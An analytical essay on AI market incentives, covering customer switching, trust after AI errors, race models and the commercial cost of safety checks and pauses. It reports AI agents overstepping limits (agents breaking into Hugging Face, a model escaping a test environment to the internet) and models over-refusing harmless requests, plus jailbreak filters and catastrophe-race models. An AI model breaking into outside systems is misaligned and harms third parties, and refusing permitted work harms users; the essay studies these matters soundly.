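Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which AI suppliers its American customers pay. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, a supplier keeps 82% of its customers after five months, about twice the share that stayed with the most successful models on OpenRouter. The two groups of customers differ, but the comparison suggests that people change models much more readily than they change suppliers. Even so, a supplier losing 4%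 a month loses 39% of its customers in a year.

About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp concluded that firms were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI, because widespread switching would have raised OpenAI's cancellations. But a firm that moved most of its spending elsewhere and kept a few OpenAI subscriptions would not show up as a cancellation.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 52% of firms using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. The adoption rates it gives imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. It also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. A firm that already pays two suppliers can quickly move its work from one to the other.

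Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian has given several reasons for firms' choices of AI provider, and wrong answers aren't prominent among them. Kharazian's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* lists threats to Anthropic that include cheap open models and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which did the same tasks for less. By August, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports Kharazian's view that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while Anthropic's Fable suffered from its high cost and strict data-storage terms. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days.

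Those reasons are a capability, a price and a contract term. Usage limits can matter too, as when subscribers complained that Fable used up their allowance in minutes. But spending records show only that a firm switched, so all these reasons are an economist's interpretation. Reliability could be part of what developers liked about OpenAI's products, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

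### What people do after seeing a mistake

Experiments can isolate the effect of an error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, based on their applications. A statistical model predicted this more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's predictions chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen it make errors. Many people rejected the model even after seeing it do better than they had.

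In a follow-up published in 2018, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. About a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. Chatbot users can nearly always edit an answer, so they may be more forgiving than the first experiment suggests.

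People using AI tools see fewer errors than participants in forecasting experiments did. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, while people using the AI car-search tool in Spatharioti's experiment often missed its errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments also couldn't switch to another algorithm, only to their own judgement. A ChatGPT user who catches a mistake can try Claude or Gemini, but has little reason to think either would have got it right.

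*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) tested whether trust recovers after an AI makes errors. Participants saw an AI's answers with its stated confidence and bet small sums on whether each answer was right. After only a few confident wrong answers, they trusted the system less and bet less well, and neither recovered easily. They were more forgiving when the AI was unsure but right, although this could cost them just as much money.

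How a developer responds to an AI's errors may matter more than the AI's later accuracy. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had people classify items with the help of an AI that became less accurate for a while and then improved. After the errors, the AI apologised, denied the problem, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or said nothing. Its accuracy was the same in every case, but trust recovered least after the denial and most after the announced update, when it ended up higher than at the start. If real customers react the same way, each new version gives them a reason to forgive the developer and stay, whether or not it makes fewer errors.

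Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less use. Between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell by ten percentage points, while the share who used them or planned to use them rose by eight. Different people may have answered each year.

### Why did ChatGPT users want GPT-4o back?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's when both models could search the web. Many users were furious anyway. They called the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the protest and found that more expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o than described relying on it for work.

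OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days of replacing it with GPT-5. Altman wrote that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier.

The protest was an imperfect test of whether users care more about tone or accuracy. Because of the faulty router, some people compared GPT-4o with a model that really was giving them worse answers. Others had built their routines around the old model and resented losing it without notice. A change in tone is also much easier for users to notice than a 45% drop in factual errors.

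It's also unclear how many people cared enough to leave. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million that August to over 800 million in October. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying users could choose it, so if they made up 5% of the total, about 2% of them were using it. A small group got OpenAI to reverse the August removal within days because they noticed the change at once and knew exactly what they wanted back. Users who get wrong answers seldom notice right away or know exactly what to ask for.

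### Leaving over a company's conduct

The clearest sign of people switching over a developer's conduct followed a military deal rather than errors. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had fallen out with it over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. TechCrunch reported figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% that day, and it reached the top of Apple's American app chart.

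A one-day jump in deletions doesn't show how many people left for good, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. The news coverage also introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it. Still, given the timing, some users almost certainly switched for political or ethical reasons.

There is less evidence that businesses do. Kharazian suggests in *How did Anthropic do it?* that choosing Anthropic may be becoming a signal of identity, like the colour of a text bubble on an iPhone. This is speculation about motives based on payment data, and firms that admire Anthropic may also think its product is better.

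Elon Musk's SpaceXAI gained business customers despite scandals over its chatbot, Grok. Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, and in early 2026 several governments investigated it over sexualised images of real people. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the share of firms paying the company rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026, the fastest growth of any AI supplier he discusses. Some firms may still have stayed away because of the scandals.

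### OpenAI's customers after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers further cases that OpenAI published on 17 September. By 26 September, the company had warned over 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

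OpenAI's revenue grew quickly during those months, rising about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. GPT-6, released in September, also sold well. New sales far exceeded any lost from customers who left over the break-in.

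OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites the Journal's anonymous sources, who partly blame the poor reception of the newest model. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of developers' spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. One early tester called GPT-6.2 almost unusable for really complex work. Altman conceded, much as he had after the GPT-4o protest, that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with.

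But GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. The incidents fit the timing better, since the disclosures had accumulated in September, but Ramp's data don't support that explanation. About 40% of firms paid OpenAI in July and 40.6% did in October. Firms' token spending in October rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and by only 0.5% at Anthropic, and we would expect the reverse if customers were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic.

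Falling prices are a more likely cause. Kharazian found that the average price per token fell by 21% in a month while total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If those two figures cover the same purchases, firms bought nearly 30% more tokens for about the same money. A supplier in such a market can have flat revenue without losing any customers.

OpenAI may still have lost business because of the incidents. Anthropic's share of firms rose by 1.1 percentage points in October while OpenAI's didn't change, so some new buyers may have avoided OpenAI. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison, though, because it disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. A customer who wanted a supplier without such incidents had few alternatives. Many large firms also sign contracts for a year or more. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out many of the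 largest corporations.

The customers' own answers also hadn't got worse. The agents had harmed outsiders, so a firm whose software still worked had no direct loss to weigh against the trouble of switching. Even direct losses don't always drive business customers away. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its recurring revenue after its faulty 2024 update, helped by long contracts and generous compensation.

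A count of firms could also miss the departures that matter most. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms in Ramp's data. If a few of those businesses moved half their work to a rival after the break-in and kept paying OpenAI for the rest, its share of firms wouldn't change. OpenAI could look for this by comparing how spending changed after the disclosures among customers whose systems its agents had affected and among similar, unaffected customers. It has published no such comparison, and no study has measured how many customers any AI developer lost because of a publicised failure.

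## Does competition reward or punish developers that add safety checks?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's customers kept getting the same answers at the same price. A check that prevented the break-in would have protected Hugging Face, whereas a citation check protects the lawyer who pays for it. Developers often describe both kinds of check as safety work, but they have different reasons to pay for each.

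A misuse filter is software that blocks requests and answers that could help someone commit, for example, a cyberattack. Most of the people it protects will never know that it protected them. An ordinary customer gets almost nothing from it, but pays for the extra computing, waits slightly longer, and occasionally has a harmless request refused.

Monitoring an AI agent can protect both customers and third parties. The same monitor might stop an agent from deleting the customer's files and from breaking into another company's server, so a customer who pays to protect their own files also pays for some of the protection other companies get. But if the developer improves the monitor in response to customers' complaints, the monitor will get better at catching file deletions and may still miss an intrusion that no customer notices.

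A developer can sell a citation check as an optional extra, but a misuse filter has to cover everybody, because an attacker would choose a version without one. That includes customers who would rather not pay for the filter. Strong demand for reliable answers can therefore leave checks that protect other people without funding. A developer might spend its profits from reliable answers on better filters, but its customers haven't asked for them.

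### How much checking pays for itself?

A developer's profit is the number of tokens it sells multiplied by what it earns on each. Checking raises the price and the wait, which puts customers off, and it brings customers in only if they notice the improvement. With the elasticities that Demirer and colleagues estimated from companies selling the same open model, the change in volume is

**new volume ÷ old volume = (price ratio)^−1.11 × (latency ratio)^−0.13 × (1 + b × s × e)**

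where e is how many percentage points the check takes off the error rate, s is the share of that improvement customers notice, and b is the extra demand from each point they notice.

If a check adds 10% to the price and 50% to latency, the developer loses about 15% of its sales, because the higher price leaves 90% of the volume and the longer wait leaves 95% of that. The developer recovers those sales only if perceived quality raises demand by about 17%. If the price rise exactly covers the cost of the check, profit per token is unchanged, so the same 17% also restores total profit.

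Suppose the check cuts the error rate from 8% to 2%. If customers notice the whole improvement, each of the six percentage points has to raise demand by 2.9% to offset the sales lost to the check. If they notice only a third of it, each noticed point has to raise demand by 8.6%. If they notice none of it, the developer loses 15% of its sales even though its answers are better. A misuse filter usually falls into this last case, however well it works, because customers don't see the attacks it prevents.

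The developer could also absorb the cost instead of raising its price. Say it charges $1 for tokens that cost 60 cents to serve, and checking adds 10 cents. It would lose only 5% of its sales, but it would earn 30 cents instead of 40 on each unit, so its profit would fall by 29%. If it raised its price, it would lose more customers, but its profit would fall by only 15%.

A profit-maximising developer adds checks until the next one would lose more money than it brings in. Where it stops depends largely on how much customers notice.

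The 17% is a rough guide, because Demirer's range for the price elasticity alone would put the required gain between 13% and 22%. A leading developer might also lose less than 15%, because it has fewer close rivals than a company hosting an open model. Demirer and colleagues found that use in programming, health and marketing was about as concentrated as if two or three equal-sized developers had shared it.

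### If everyone has to check

Customers can buy the same model elsewhere if one seller raises its price, but if every seller adds the same check, they can only pay more, use less AI or stop using it. Demirer and colleagues say that demand for AI as a whole is substantially less elastic than demand for a single seller, although they don't estimate by how much. If total demand were a quarter as responsive to both price and latency, a check added by every developer would reduce each one's sales by about 4%, compared with 15% for a developer that added it alone.

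The rule would have to cover every supplier that customers might switch to. An American law that left out Chinese open models, which many American firms already use, would give customers an easy way to avoid the check.

### Races and the safety tax

Developers also compete to build the next model, and safety work can slow them down. A *safety tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost usefulness that a developer accepts to make a system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) takes the term from the researcher Paul Christiano and models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When safety takes little away from performance, developers stay careful even with a close rival. Otherwise, giving a careful developer cheaper computing power doesn't reliably make AI safer unless that developer is much more careful than its competitors.

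Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the best-known race models in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm starts with some level of capability and can cut safety to improve its chance of winning. If the winner has cut too much, its system may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The model uses a number called *enmity*, e, for how much a firm minds losing. At 0, it's just as happy for a rival to win. At 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. With n evenly matched firms and a chance S of avoiding disaster, each firm's average payoff is

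**S/n + (1 − e) × S × (n − 1)/n**

With three firms and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the average payoff is 0.80 when enmity is 0 and 0.27 when it is 1. When enmity is 0, a firm gains nothing by cutting safety to win. At 1, each firm has a reason to cut safety, but if they all do, none is more likely to win and all face a greater risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when firms know more about each other's progress. A firm that knows its lead is small has less room to be careful than one that knows it's far ahead.

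*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competition might lead companies to cut safety until winning is barely worth it, even after counting the reputation and customers that come with being first.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers also earn revenue before anyone wins the final prize. In each round, two developers choose whether to take precautions, and they split that round's revenue in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, a developer that skips them while its rival takes them earns two thirds of the round's revenue and also advances faster toward the final prize.

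People's choices in such a race seem to depend on their position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But a two-player game leaves out most of what a company has to lose.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gap between racing and slowing down together. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a racing lab will accept it:

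**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Suppose there are three labs (N = 3), the monthly discount rate (r) is 0.25%, the effect of a month's lead on a lab's odds of winning (κ) is 7.5%, and the prize's share of the industry's value (π) is one half. For one lab to justify slowing down alone, the delay would have to reduce risk by about 8.3% a month. If all three had to slow down together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because a shared delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning and each lab would take the whole risk into account instead of a third of it.

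On these assumptions, racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%. One lab slowing down alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so it can't show a lab gaining business by being careful.

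### Can a developer profit from being careful?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can reward developers for safety practices. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

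The argument is strongest for staff, because AI researchers are scarce, understand the risks better than most customers, and can see from the inside whether a company keeps its promises. A researcher who turns down a higher salary to work at a more careful lab helps pay for other people's safety, which customers have little reason to do.

But many of those researchers doubt that this is enough. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development. It says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has also said that if one lab paused on its own, "it would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

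Governments can also make trust valuable. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, or about $126 million a day, so a developer would pay a lot to avoid such a ban. But officials don't always want more safeguards, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its models showed.

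Economic theory supports part of Amodei's case. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing firms, such as travel agencies, that buy a chatbot from one developer. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a penalty. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and can take business from the others, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits.

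The developer may still spend too little on safety, because its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors that cost the agencies something. If a chatbot helped a stranger commit fraud and nobody traced it back to the agency, the agency would bear none of the cost. The model therefore supports the claim that competition rewards reliability, but not the claim that it rewards protecting outsiders.

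Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a careful company in the lead also speeds up its rivals. Amodei accepts this, but says leading also lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices. Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still far too weak to justify the extra speed. He also suspects that some recruits may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

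Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while it called for a slowdown. Karpf sees this as a reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves. It also means that a reputation for caution hadn't stopped Anthropic from selling its models. But Anthropic's popular coding products could explain its success just as well, and no study has separated their effect from that of its reputation.

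### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in and to tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

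OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored during training and testing, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). If monitoring customers' agents took the same share of computing power, and computing made up half the price customers paid, the price would have to rise by 10%, as in the example above.

When OpenAI paused, its revenue had grown by 18% from the first quarter to the second, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were unhappy that it was behind Anthropic. Meta didn't pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI.

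OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model got out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by The Verge. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

Customers didn't visibly punish OpenAI for either pause, since GPT-6 sold well and the share of firms paying OpenAI held steady. But the pauses mainly affected models that customers couldn't buy yet. Altman said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Any lost sales would therefore show up months later and be hard to separate from everything else that affects a new model's sales. There is no evidence that the pauses caused GPT-6.2's poor reception.

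There's no sign that the pauses attracted customers either. OpenAI was fixing a problem it had caused, so a firm looking for a careful supplier had little reason to be impressed.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

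Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs arrived six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%, reducing its value by nearly 4%.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept using the 14-day wait, Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

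Outsiders also can't be sure that the delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work, which would be harder to explain away. Buyers have trouble judging a company's restraint, much as they have trouble judging the quality of an answer, so a careful developer may not get credit for its restraint.

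Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so a swing of that size wasn't unusual and may have had other causes. It's too soon for spending data to show how customers reacted.

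Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which could cost it much more than the training delay. Its sales were running at $65 billion a year in July. If a new model would have raised them by 10%, each month of waiting costs over $500 million in sales. As long as Anthropic keeps to this policy, a better filter lets it sell a better model sooner, so customers' demand for the model gives it a financial incentive to improve the filter. A rival that releases its models without waiting for better filters doesn't have this incentive.

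Rivals have followed Anthropic on some things. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and urged the industry to slow down. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his call within a day, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against the idea. On 29 September, all five companies and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator.

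The accord is some of the best evidence for a race to the top, but the summer's break-ins had alarmed the whole industry, and the White House was involved. The companies also agreed to the less demanding part of Amodei's proposal. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

### Refusals and the price of filters

Users notice a safety measure when it gets in their way. In 2023, they mocked Meta's Llama 2 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a routine way to stop a program. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 250 harmless questions that contained alarming words, and it refused 38% of them outright. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, and advertised Claude 3 as less likely to do so.

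Competition probably helped here, because refusing harmless questions protects nobody. But a developer can also reduce refusals by blocking fewer dangerous requests, and most customers couldn't tell the difference.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested a filter designed to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with dangerous weapons. It cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A version published a year later added about 1% to computing costs and refused about one harmless request in 2,000.

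If computing makes up half the price, the first filter would raise the price by 12% and reduce a developer's sales by about 12%, on Demirer's estimate. The second would reduce sales by about half a percent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the filter cheaper, and the improvement also makes it easier for rivals to adopt one. This is the most encouraging evidence here for anyone who wants developers to protect outsiders, because a developer loses fewer sales by adding a safety measure that customers barely notice.

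A filter that refuses one time in 2,000 on average may refuse biologists and security researchers far more often, because many of their questions look dangerous. Users who can't get their work done will try a rival, but these refusal rates don't show how many have.

### Which remedy for which problem?

Policies to encourage checking tackle different obstacles.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
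|---|---|---|
| Publishing error rates | Buyers can't tell who checks more | Does little for people who aren't buyers |
| Liability | Developers don't pay for harm to others | Victims have to trace the harm, and developers can pay only so much |
| Procurement rules | Too few buyers ask for safety | Affects only suppliers that want the contract |
| Common standards | Careful developers lose business to careless ones | Must cover every close rival |

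Publishing error rates increases s, the share of an improvement that customers notice. If customers in the earlier example noticed all of the improvement instead of a third, each point they noticed would have to raise demand by only 2.9% instead of 8.6%. The error rates would have to come from a test that developers can't choose themselves. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and public reports of serious incidents. Buyers could learn about harm to outsiders from incident reports, but only buyers who care about that harm would act on them.

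Liability gives developers a reason to add safety checks even if their customers don't value them. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed safety regulations. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, saving society an expected $500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $20 billion in damages, the filter saves it an expected $20 million a year, which is less than the filter costs, so the developer won't buy it.

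A large customer can require safety measures as a condition of its contract. In the example where checking cost 15% of sales, contracts worth the same amount would make up the loss. Because a misuse filter has to cover everyone, a government that required one across a developer's products would also protect people who never deal with the government. The Pentagon dispute is a warning that a powerful buyer can also use its contracts to remove limits.

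Common standards most directly address the fear of losing business to a careless rival. In Tsoy's model, a minimum level of safety leads to more spending on safety, but a very strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that a weak minimum can make AI less safe. If the law requires only the firms that adapt an AI model to meet a low standard, the original developer may do less safety work and leave it to those firms. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, so the result depends on assumptions about costs and bargaining that nobody has tested on real companies.

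Requiring labs to do more safety work may not slow their race. In Gan's model, labs race harder when they must all spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but adding a common speed limit reduces it to 4%. In theory, labs would also slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late or keep some discoveries secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

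Competing developers can't simply agree among themselves to limit the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. American competition law assesses many joint standards case by case, and Gan suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. Lifland argues that an American limit wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

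Any limit also makes cheating more valuable, since a lab that secretly continues while the others wait will gain an advantage. Evaluators inside each company could catch some of this cheating. They would also help customers, staff and regulators judge whether a delay is genuine or merely convenient for the company.
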